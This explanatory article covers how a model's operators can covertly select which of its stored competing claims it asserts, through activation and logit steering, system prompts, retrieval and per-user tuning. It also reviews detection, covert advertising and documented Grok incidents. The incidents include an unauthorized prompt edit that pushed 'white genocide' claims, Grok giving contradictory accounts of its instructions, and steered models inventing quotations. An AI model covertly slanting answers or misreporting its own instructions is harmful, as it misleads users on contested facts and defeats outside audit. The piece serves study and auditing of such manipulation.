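# Steering which stored claim a language model asserts: covert slanting, detection and control

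## What it means for a model to store competing claims

Large language models, the text-prediction systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of writing that contain contradictory claims. For example, Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and honour him every year on a national Radio Day. A model that has learned from both traditions stores two incompatible answers, and the people who run it can influence which one it gives in several ways, some of them invisible to users. The least visible techniques act on the model's internal numbers. These techniques exist, but no published evidence so far shows a company using them to tilt answers on contested subjects.

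In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven widely used models, in twelve languages, who invented radio and about twenty other disputed inventions and discoveries. The models named Popov in 85 per cent of their answers to Russian questions and in 48 per cent of their answers in the other eleven languages. They named Marconi in almost all their answers, whatever the language. Guey, Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model "contains all of them" and brings different claimants forward in different languages.

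However, a model can name a man without crediting him with the invention. Only 0.8 per cent of the radio answers presented a single inventor as settled fact, and more than three-quarters treated the matter as open. The usual answer is therefore a third one, that people dispute the credit, and anyone who wanted the model to say simply "Popov" would have to steer it away from that answer. The models hedge less on some other inventions, giving one name and no rival in 23.6 per cent of the answers about insulin and 10 per cent of those about the airplane.

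Competing claims are incompatible answers to the same question, stored in a model's parameters during training. The word "stored" needs explaining because nothing in a model looks like a list of facts.

### From training text to an answer

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed sequence of calculations that uses them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual token a higher score. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Sentences that put "Marconi" near "invented the radio" shift the parameters one way, sentences about Popov shift them another, and both have a lasting effect. The parameters stop changing when training ends.

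When the model receives a question, it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 28 to 48 of them in many of the small models whose internals researchers study. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below and adds a correction. These numbers are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each text, using parameters that stay the same for every user. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, so information from the word "radio" can reach the last position, where the answer will begin. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, and earlier research links it to recalling facts.

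After the top layer the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "Marconi" has a logit of 2, "Popov" has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The formula gives Marconi 73 per cent and Popov 27. A sampler then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. The temperature setting controls how strongly the sampler favours the token with the highest logit. At zero it always picks that token, so a user could ask the question a thousand times without seeing "Popov".

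According to *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model is expected to give one answer a high probability when a fact appears often in the training text and always in the same form, and to spread the probability over several answers when the fact appears in several versions. A model may also spread probability evenly because it has learned very little about the subject, so uncertainty alone does not prove that it has stored competing claims.

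Researchers can track how an answer forms with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token probabilities as though the network ended there. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) used it to study conflicts they had planted in a model. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of those people a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the university. They then further trained one copy of an existing model on all the biographies and another copy on the same people with the contradictions removed. In the 48-layer model GPT2-XL, uncertainty about the next token fell through the middle layers in both copies. From around layer 40, it kept falling in the copy trained without contradictions but rose in the other as probability moved to rival answers.

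Pham and colleagues looked for a general-purpose set of attention heads that settles such conflicts and did not find one. Their results fit an explanation in which separate circuits (groups of components that work together) each hold one of the rival facts, and the wording of the prompt determines which circuit gives the stronger signal. They call this evidence inconclusive, and planted facts may differ from facts a model learned naturally. When they intervened to switch the model's answer, answers based on real-world facts were harder to change than those based on fictional ones.

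### Conflicts in memory and conflicts in the prompt

A model draws on its parameters, often called its memory, and also on whatever text accompanies the question. Researchers sort knowledge conflicts by where the two sides come from. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) both take over the same division from an earlier survey:

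- In a conflict within memory, the parameters themselves hold inconsistent answers, and differently worded versions of one question bring out different ones.
- In a conflict between memory and supplied text, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.
- In a conflict between supplied texts, two passages in the prompt contradict each other, perhaps because one is out of date or someone planted it.

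The radio question belongs under the first heading. For the second, Fouilhé and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Across 31 models, the larger ones tended to answer from memory more often, but rewording the question could change a single model's rate by tens of percentage points. The logit lens again showed the two candidate answers separating decisively only in the second half of the network.

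Supplied texts often conflict because even a single reference work can contradict itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WikiContradict* page shows questions that two Wikipedia passages answer differently. For one question, the passages give 1952 and 1965 as the year a French psychologist became a director of his institute. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that seven models leaned consistently toward whichever evidence came earlier in the prompt. A deployer who controls the order of documents therefore has some influence over the answer without changing the model.

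### Static, changing and disputed facts

Marjanović and colleagues also introduced the usual division of facts into static, temporal and disputable. A static fact has one possible answer, while the answer to a temporal fact changes with time and the answer to a disputable fact changes with viewpoint. Because people outside AI labs can't count the versions of a fact in a model's training data, the researchers used edits to an entry in the Wikidata database as a proxy for change over time, and Wikipedia edits that contributors reversed as a proxy for dispute. After filtering out vandalism and rewordings, they had 694 disputable questions with two answers each.

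The substitutes are rough. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), which repeated the work, points out that many of the supposedly temporal facts had never changed. It also describes conflicting findings that matter for control. Marjanović and colleagues had found that, surprisingly, supplied text overrode static facts more easily than changing or disputed ones, whereas results on a rival benchmark showed that temporal facts were easier to update. It seems unsafe to assume that a contested answer is either easy or hard to change with a document in the prompt.

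Changing facts give the clearest evidence that a model can store two answers in the same parameters. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 handovers of office, including those of heads of government, company chairs and head coaches. They asked four small models who holds each post, with and without a date in the question. They discarded cases where a model gave the newer name too little probability even with the date, because the model might lack the fact. A case counted as a conflict if the model favoured the older name without the date and the newer name with it. Depending on the model, 4 to 10 per cent of the remaining cases were conflicts. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of these conflicts, so the parameters held the newer fact even though the model favoured the older one by default.

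For a question like that there is a right answer today, and choosing it is a repair. Disputed facts offer no such footing, and they are a mixed lot:

- Sovereignty: *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands, which China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, showed a model placing Ceuta in Spain when the question came in Spanish or English and in Morocco when it came in Arabic.
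- Shared credit: the Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, and an answer that names one of them is correct but incomplete.
- Definitions: whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer depends partly on where the measurer puts the source and the mouth.
- Values: whether Western sanctions on Russia are justified is a question that no measurement settles.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, studied the last sort. He had three current models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and scored their answers on a scale from -100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). The average was about -70 in Ukrainian and -45 in Russian. The language changed how strongly the answers leaned, but the average was pro-Ukrainian in every language. On questions of value, which claim a model asserts is often a matter of degree.

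### What "belief" means

Researchers often write that a model believes something. In a modest sense, this means that the model has a stored disposition to assert it, so its parameters make that answer likely when a certain question is asked. A model believes that Popov invented the radio if some ordinary wording of the question brings out that answer, and it can believe at the same time that Marconi did. Belief in this sense does not imply conviction, experience or consistency.

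*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" in a fuller sense, to mean the probability that a model assigns to a hidden concept, such as a personality it might adopt. In this account, the log-odds of the concept are the sum of a starting level and the weight of evidence in the prompt. Examples in the prompt add evidence, and changing the model's activations shifts the starting level. The formula closely predicted the behaviour of the models tested, but nearly all the tests concerned personas, and none concerned disputed history.

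Niwa, Kaneko and Inui use a stronger sense of belief in *文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？*. They define beliefs as propositions that a model takes to be true and that are connected in a system by logic, cause and meaning. They tested whether new information in a prompt spreads through that system as it should, and their results suggest that in current models it does not. This is a reason to keep to the modest sense. For example, a model that someone has pushed into answering "Popov" may still put Marconi first when it describes early radio two questions later.

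### Selection, insertion, lying and emphasis

Belief selection means changing at run time which of a model's competing claims it asserts, without retraining it. Two techniques directly change numbers the model computes. Activation steering changes the activations while the model answers. In a common version, a researcher runs many prompts of one kind and many of a contrasting kind, averages the activations for each, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction d. The researcher then replaces an activation v with v + m·d, where m sets the strength. Logit steering acts later, changing the scores, or logits. In the invented example above, adding 2 to Popov's logit reverses the odds, giving Popov a probability of 73 per cent.

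Insertion, by contrast, changes the model's parameters. The fictional biographies of Pham and colleagues are a pure case, since no model could have learned about those people before. Chupilkin cites research which found that extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media shifts a model's responses. This is also insertion, or at least it strengthens claims the model already stored.

An operator can also instruct a model to lie, for example by saying that Gutenberg invented the radio. Training gave the model almost no tendency to produce that claim, and a user who looked it up would find nobody defending it. The answer "Popov" is harder to fault because published work supports it. But selecting a stored claim can become lying too, as when the operator tells the model to answer "Popov" and add that no historian disagrees.

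Emphasis can also favor one side, through the choice of which true sentences to include. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about regulation. One dwells on consumer protection and accountability, the other on compliance costs and lost flexibility, and neither contains an error. Much of what Guey and colleagues measured is closer to emphasis than to selection, because most answers admitted the dispute and the language affected who appeared in them. Any of these four can produce a slant, a systematic tilt of answers toward one side of a contested question.

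### Where an operator can alter the answer

The provider is the organisation that makes a model available, and the deployer is the organisation that runs it in a product. They may be the same company. What the user meets is the served system, which is everything that produces the answer on the screen. Camargo breaks it into eight parts, each a point at which somebody can change the result. Three of them shape the parameters before any user arrives:

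- **Base training:** the choice of text determines which claims the model stores and how strongly.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on sample answers teaches the model to respond in a particular way.
- **Preference training:** people or other models compare answers, and the training makes the winning kind more likely.

The other five act while the system is running, and belief selection happens through them:

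- **System prompt:** the deployer places instructions ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight.
- **Retrieval:** software fetches documents and puts them in front of the model along with the question.
- **Activations:** an added direction pushes the internal calculation toward one answer.
- **Logits:** a rule raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens just before the sampler picks one.
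- **Sampler:** settings such as temperature determine how often anything but the top-scoring token gets through.

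## The case that choosing among stored claims is a hidden threat

The people who run a served system can change any of those last five parts without retraining the model or telling anyone. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo warns that such changes could tilt what a widely used assistant says about politics or products. The paper consists of formulas and hypothetical cases, which Camargo says show "architectural feasibility, not evidence of actual misconduct".

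Camargo is mostly concerned with emphasis, and the research on competing claims extends the worry to disputed facts. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. Models store rival claims about many contested questions.
2. A change at run time can make a model assert one of these claims more often.
3. The change adds no text to the conversation, so there is no hidden instruction for a user to extract.
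4. Each answer is defensible on its own, because real people hold the claim and published sources support it.
5. Users tend to believe what the assistant tells them, or to act on it.
6. Auditors outside the company cannot trace the tilt to its cause.

If all six are true, whoever controls the deployed system could shift what many people read about a disputed topic, with little risk of exposure.

Experiments can test the premises about storage, run-time control and users' reactions. The premise that the change adds no text follows from how the software works. Whether an answer is defensible is partly a judgement about the subject and partly an empirical question, because steering may damage answers as well as slant them. The premise about auditors rests on a mathematical proof, which covers auditors who see only answers, and on facts about how much access companies allow.

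There is good evidence that models store competing claims on some questions. Hossain and colleagues found both an old and a new office-holder stored in the same parameters, though only in a small share of cases. It is unclear how many disputed questions leave a model close to evenly balanced between competing claims.

### Changing an answer at run time

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) demonstrates activation steering in a political setting. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18 of 32, the classifier found a direction that separates the parties. Given one tweet from each party, it can tell which is which about 94 per cent of the time.

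Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for insuring every American when pushed to the left, and wrote that the policy would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. The prompt and the parameters were the same both times. But the method did not always work. When the topic was repealing Obamacare, both pushes produced arguments against it.

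*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that altering the outputs of selected attention heads produced similar shifts in several languages. These results concern opinions more than rival factual claims, and a few striking examples are little evidence of reliability. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out that researchers often have to try many steering strengths, generating full answers at each, before they find one that works.

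### The arithmetic of a small push

Camargo writes logit steering as an addition to the score of each possible next token:

z′_t(w) = z_t(w) + λ · s_t(w | x, w_<t, u, e)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is a position in the answer, and w is a candidate token for that position.
- z_t(w) is the model's own logit for w, and z′_t(w) is the altered one.
- s_t is a scoring function that the operator supplies. It is positive for tokens the operator wants to see more often and negative for those the operator wants to see less often.
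- x is the input, and w_<t is the part of the answer already written.
- u is optional information about the user.
- e is the operator's objective, such as a viewpoint or a brand to favour.
- λ is the strength of the push. At zero, the model answers as it normally would.

Turning the new logits into probabilities gives:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s_t(w | x, w_<t, u, e))

The rule multiplies each token's original probability by a factor, then rescales the results to add up to one. Because the score can depend on the question and the text so far, the rule can leave most conversations unchanged and act only when a disputed answer is about to begin. A rule that always favoured "Popov" would push the name into answers about other subjects.

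Suppose a model gives two rival claims equal chances, and the operator adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one of them. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so they start at zero here. The odds rise from 1 to e^0.5, about 1.65, which gives the favoured claim a probability of 1.65/2.65, or about 62 per cent. Over a million answers, the model asserts that claim about 622,500 times instead of 500,000. A user who asked the question five times would still have a 91 per cent chance of seeing the other claim at least once. Camargo makes the general point that an effect too small to matter in one conversation can become large when a system repeats it across a population.

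The example starts from the most favourable position. If the model asserts a claim only 5 per cent of the time, the same push raises this to 8 per cent, or about 30,000 extra assertions per million answers. If the sampler always picks the top-scoring token, a push has no effect until it is large enough to close the gap between the two claims' scores, and then it changes every answer. A small change in how often the model asserts a claim in response to a single question therefore requires some randomness in the sampler.

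In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) built a working version of logit steering. They used word counts to find the words typical of a certain kind of writing, such as text for beginners. As the model wrote, they added a constant to the logits of the most typical words among those it already rated as likely. This required no training and no access to the model's layers. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting alone produced the intended reading level in 37 per cent of cases and logit steering in 85 per cent, as judged by a second model. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of steering, because the version of Llama they used had not been trained to follow instructions.

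Their targets were reading level, politeness and toxicity, and disputed facts may be easier or harder to steer. A rule can easily favour one inventor's name over another's, but there is much less difference for it to use when the rival claims have nearly the same wording, such as "the sanctions are justified" and "the sanctions are not justified".

Google already alters token choice on a large scale, though to watermark text rather than slant it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google's SynthID-Text system changes the sampling step so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-written. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the researchers compared about 20 million Gemini chatbot responses, some with the watermark and some without, and users'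 ratings showed no difference in quality. Camargo treats watermarking as a precedent, and it shows that a company can alter token choice in a mass-market product without spoiling the text. It is weak evidence that users would fail to notice a slant, because a watermark favours tokens by a pseudorandom rule that ignores which claim they support.

### Why a tilt is harder to see than a ban

Outright censorship sets the probability of the forbidden words to zero. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls explicit refusals, including error messages and stock denials, "hard censorship", and answers that leave out critical elements of the subject "soft censorship". Researchers can find the hard kind by counting how often exactly the same refusal recurs. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, looks for refusals, missing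 key terms and evasive answers, and also examines the model's written-out reasoning. In all these cases something is missing, and an auditor who knows the subject can notice it.

A soft tilt can be hard to detect from a model's answers alone. At 62:38, the model still asserts both claims, and either would look normal in an unaltered model. To recognise the change, an auditor would have to know that the split used to be 50:50, which usually requires a reference model or earlier records. Camargo adds that an operator can change the rule at any time, so a model with the same name and version may answer differently in March and June.

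Activation and logit steering also leave less evidence in the conversation than system prompts or retrieved documents do, because they add no text to the prompt. Users sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt, and the content of retrieved documents may show up in the answer. Camargo lists response times, token probabilities, controlled comparisons and direct inspection of the servers as possible ways to expose changes to activations or logits. Employees who can read the steering's code, settings and list of numbers could also leak them.

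The premise that each answer stays defensible has mixed support. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that an answer with correct product names, prices and links can still mislead by nudging the reader, so checking facts would not reveal the problem. But Tam's steering made the model invent evidence. At the lowest strength tested, steering the model rightward produced a quotation attributed to a real congressman, Mo Brooks, warning of a tax increase of 20 to 30 per cent. Tam could find no source for it. Other answers attributed invented statements to Barack Obama and well-known doctors.

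Readers can check a false quotation, and a pattern of them would attract attention. It is unclear how much of the invention the steering caused. Tam prints the answers from the two pushes beside answers with the partisan direction removed, but not beside ordinary, unsteered ones. One of the answers with the direction removed also had an invented byline. A larger model might also invent less. For now, the premise seems more likely to hold for a small push between two well-documented claims than for a strong push along a broad political direction.

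### Probability placement

Camargo calls the commercial version probability placement, by analogy with product placement in films. An undisclosed rule makes a general-purpose assistant more likely to favour a sponsor in what looks like ordinary advice. The assistant might mention the sponsor's product more often, put it first, or describe it with words such as "reliable". It might bring up a competitor's drawbacks while leaving out the sponsor's own, or keep recommending the product however the user rewords the question.

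Computer scientists have proposed auctions in which advertisers bid for influence over the tokens of a generated advertisement. Camargo is concerned instead with text that the reader does not know is advertising. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) gives the example of a coding assistant told to use commercial software where a free alternative exists. The programmer asked for working code and may never think of the choice as a sale.

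Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, measure commercial influence by how much the intervention raises the probability that a product is recommended. They argue that influence becomes harder to detect as it moves from naming a product to framing a subject. For example, a user who asks about tiredness might read mostly about vitamin deficiencies, and little about sleep or exercise, because supplement makers paid for that emphasis. The answer names no product, so there is no particular sentence to mark as sponsored.

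*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that concealed promotion can work. When a chatbot was instructed to promote certain books covertly, 40.7 per cent of participants chose one of them, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page. The promotion came from written instructions to the model, so the result supports the premise about users but not the one about steering. Choosing an e-book is also a much smaller step than changing one's mind about a disputed fact.

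Qiu and Mei reviewed the official documentation of the main assistants as of May 2026 and found no production system with a disclosed auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that sponsored material is labelled and separate. Before that test began, The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* relayed a report that employees had discussed having models weave sponsored content into answers, as one option among several. The report doesn't show that OpenAI built such a product. Probability placement would break OpenAI's promise, but published documentation can't show whether a company is doing it secretly.

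### A different push for each user

The u in the formula lets the strength of the push, λ, vary from person to person. In Camargo's illustration, the system applies a low λ to people it predicts will resist the favoured view and a high λ to those it predicts will be receptive. Starting from 50:50, a λ of 0.2 would give the first group the favoured claim 55 per cent of the time, and a λ of 1 would give it to the second group 73 per cent of the time. An auditor using new accounts with no history might get no push at all.

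Camargo presents this as technically possible but does not claim that companies do it. Some of the software it would require is already public. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM add-on for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The add-on can steer activations, and the operator can set a different direction or strength for each request. The operator would still need a good way to predict who is receptive, which the add-on does not provide.

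### Who could do it

Five kinds of actor could attempt this, and they need very different access:

- A provider that serves its own model controls the parameters, the serving software and the sampler, so it needs nothing from anyone else. It might act for a paying advertiser or simply favour its own products. Qiu and Mei separate these cases because the first calls for disclosure and the second for competition law.
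- A deployer of open weights, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download, has almost the same control over run-time behaviour. IBM's add-on reads the layers, direction and strength from a settings file and slows the model only slightly. Its maintainers intend it for legitimate adjustments and for monitoring, such as spotting malicious prompts. A deployer that rents a closed model over the internet usually cannot reach the activations, and has to rely on the system prompt, retrieval and whatever settings the provider offers.
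- An insider needs permission to change the settings of the live system, and has to get the change past colleagues who review it. The parameters stay the same, so a check that compares the model file with the approved copy would find nothing wrong.
- An outsider could tamper with a component that many deployers share. Ko and colleagues hope that developers will exchange settings files. A steering direction is a long list of numbers, and a deployer who installed one without testing it could not tell by reading it which way it pushes. The outsider needs only to get the altered file accepted. Outsiders can also plant text on web pages that an assistant retrieves, which takes no access to the system at all but does leave text for others to find.
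- A state needs no technical access if it can give orders to a provider or deployer. In Camargo's hypothetical case, the authorities issue guidelines on how AI systems should frame certain topics, and the company turns them into a scoring rule. The system goes on answering normally about everything else. The order itself would be hard to keep secret if it applied to many companies, although a law could also forbid them to disclose it.

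## The case that it adds little to the control deployers already have

Most deployers already have easier ways to slant an answer, such as editing the system prompt. A few words of ordinary text can also select which stored claim a model asserts. Hossain and colleagues got the newer office-holder in most of their conflicts just by including a date in the question.

The sceptical argument is that anyone who can alter a model's activations or logits controls the software that runs it, and so can usually edit the prompt and often retrain the model as well. Steering therefore creates a new danger only if it takes fewer resources, is more precise or is harder to detect than the methods such a person already has.

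| Method | Cost | Precision | Access needed | Trace left | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training text | Very high | Low: effects spread to other subjects | Control of training | New parameters, records of the data | Slow: requires retraining |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Moderate | Moderate: effects can spread beyond the examples | The parameters, or a provider's fine-tuning service | New parameters, training examples | Easy if the operator kept the old version |
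| System prompt | Almost nothing | Uneven: broad instructions overshoot or fall short | Permission to edit the prompt | Readable text, which users can sometimes extract | Minutes |
| Retrieval | Low | Good on narrow topics, if the model follows the documents | Control of the search, or of pages it finds | Documents and often citations | Quick |
| Activation steering | Low to run, but finding a direction and strength takes work | Uneven: can also damage answers | The layers of the running model | Settings and a list of numbers on the server | Quick, and can vary by request |
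| Logit steering | Low | Good for names and brands, poor for claims with similar wording | The token scores, or a setting that adjusts them | A rule on the server | Quick, and can vary by request |

Steering is no easier to use than a system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the system prompt as a "practical and low-effort mechanism" for a provider that wants to influence a model's politics, and anyone who can write a sentence can use it. The paper leaves open whether anyone can reliably guide a model to a consistent ideological stance. A more precise method could therefore still be useful, but steering has so far given weak results on real-world facts.

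Steering can be concealed because it adds no text to the conversation. This is the strongest argument that it poses a new threat, but fine-tuning adds no text either. A provider could even approximate steering that varies from person to person by keeping two fine-tuned versions and sending some users to the second. The remaining difference is that only fine-tuning changes the parameter file, which doesn't matter to members of the public using a closed model because they never see the file.

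### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

The fullest public record of someone slanting a deployed chatbot concerns Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it answers users in public threads. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on other subjects. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim that white farmers there face genocide. The claim was already in the news because the Trump administration had just resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States.

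Users noticed the remarks because they were so out of place. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that they appeared in replies to questions such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned, and what happened in a wrestling match. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. When users complained, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

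Asking the chatbot for an explanation didn't help much. Some replies stated that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but its reply to CNBC denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea.

The fault lasted several hours. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, said that at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X. The change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies. xAI said that whoever did it had got round the existing review process. It promised three remedies:

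- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not say who made the change, what exactly the new wording was, or how it got past review. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the prompts that the company then published as mostly technical instructions, with no evidence of an attempt to influence content. On 15 May Grok had also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, suggesting that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. xAI blamed the same change. The Decoder's guess is that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" had spread to a subject its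 writer did not have in mind, but the only source for that wording is Grok itself.

The episode supports the sceptics on how little effort and access slanting requires, since a single prompt edit changed what a major chatbot told the public. It is less clear that the problem was discovered because the instruction was written in text. Anyone could see that the answers were absurd without reading the prompt. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African farms, users might have taken the replies for Grok's ordinary opinion. A steering direction applied to every conversation could have been noticed just as quickly.

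### Other documented cases

A similar, earlier incident in February 2025 also involved the system prompt, which included an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

In July xAI openly changed the prompt, publishing an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Another new line told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI gave a different cause, saying that a software update had brought back outdated instructions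 for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*), but both explanations involve written instructions.

Retrieval caused a third problem that month. Willison (2025) reports xAI's admission that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that, although xAI said nobody had told it to do so.

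Because xAI had published its prompts, the New York Times could test them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that journalists put 41 political questions to Grok under each successive prompt. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the early July prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July the changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, though answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version of Grok that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers, so the journalists had something close to a reference model.

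This is good evidence that prompts can slant a model quickly and cheaply, but also that they are imprecise. Musk complained about this in a post that Maginative reproduces, writing that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the base model underneath the product, and Musk was counting on the next one to be better. He had complete access to the model and strongly wanted to change its answers, yet at least in public he was looking to retraining and did not mention steering.

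The 2026 cases show slants for which no one is clearly responsible. The Washington Post tested six companies' models on political questions, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 80 per cent of the time. Grok and Arya also gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones, although the right-wing platform Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles". Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder says Grok probably learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their output. If so, training text influenced the answers more than the owners' stated aims did.

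Miyazaki and Hall asked five models which party a voter in Japan should choose. When the voter held left-leaning views, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties took identical positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to retrieval, because the party's website and newspaper are fully open and the models cited them heavily, often misclassifying the newspaper as independent journalism. Four more powerful models showed the same patterns in March 2026. This can happen without any provider intending it, but a provider that controlled the list of permitted sources could produce a similar effect on purpose.

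The most lopsided result is from October 2026, and its cause is unknown. A research team called Convovo used the programming interfaces that the companies sell to developers to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American elections. The team asked three times per election, with web search on. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, or 97 per cent, and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038, or 92 per cent. Each model also refused several hundred times.

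With search off and the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in only 43. Because the test changed both the search setting and the question, it can't show whether search produced the Republican answers. Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could not see or remove. They may just be directions for using the search tool, but they show that a provider can place text in front of a paying developer's question without revealing what it says. The ordinary chat apps refused the same question.

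Among these cases, those with a reasonably clear cause resulted from written instructions, retrieved documents or training. There is no evidence pointing specifically to activation or logit steering in any of them.

### Legitimate uses, and the need to choose

Much work on steering is meant to improve answers. For example, a company's help assistant should follow the current manual even if the model was trained on an older one.

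Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested a programming version of this problem on three Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model write Python code, then repeated the task with a note saying that a function the model had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using the old function. When the note also named a replacement, code that followed the note was less likely to work. Written instructions are therefore not always adequate, even for a harmless purpose. But steering was not a strong alternative, because across this task and simple factual questions it improved the researchers' success in choosing whether a model relied on its memory or the prompt by at most 12.6 per cent over a random baseline.

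Other researchers use steering to reduce political bias. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, turned the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, into pairs of opposing prompts. They ran the pairs through two models with 7 billion parameters and trained a classifier to separate the activations, as Tam did with tweets. Adding a combination of the resulting directions at five layers cut measured bias on social questions by about half. On economic questions, the same method cut bias by less than 5 per cent, and a direction from a single layer cut it by about 30 per cent at best.

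Their measure of bias needs some caution. It counts politically typical words in an answer:

bias = (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of words from two opposing lists. On social questions, "equality" and "diversity" are on the progressive list, and "heritage" and "traditional" are on the conservative one. An answer that uses one word from each list scores zero, even if it argues entirely for one side. Steering could also lower the score by changing an answer's vocabulary without changing the opinion it expresses. Whoever writes the lists decides what counts as neutral, and a deployer could reverse the sign of the direction to push the other way, so the same technique can remove a slant or add one.

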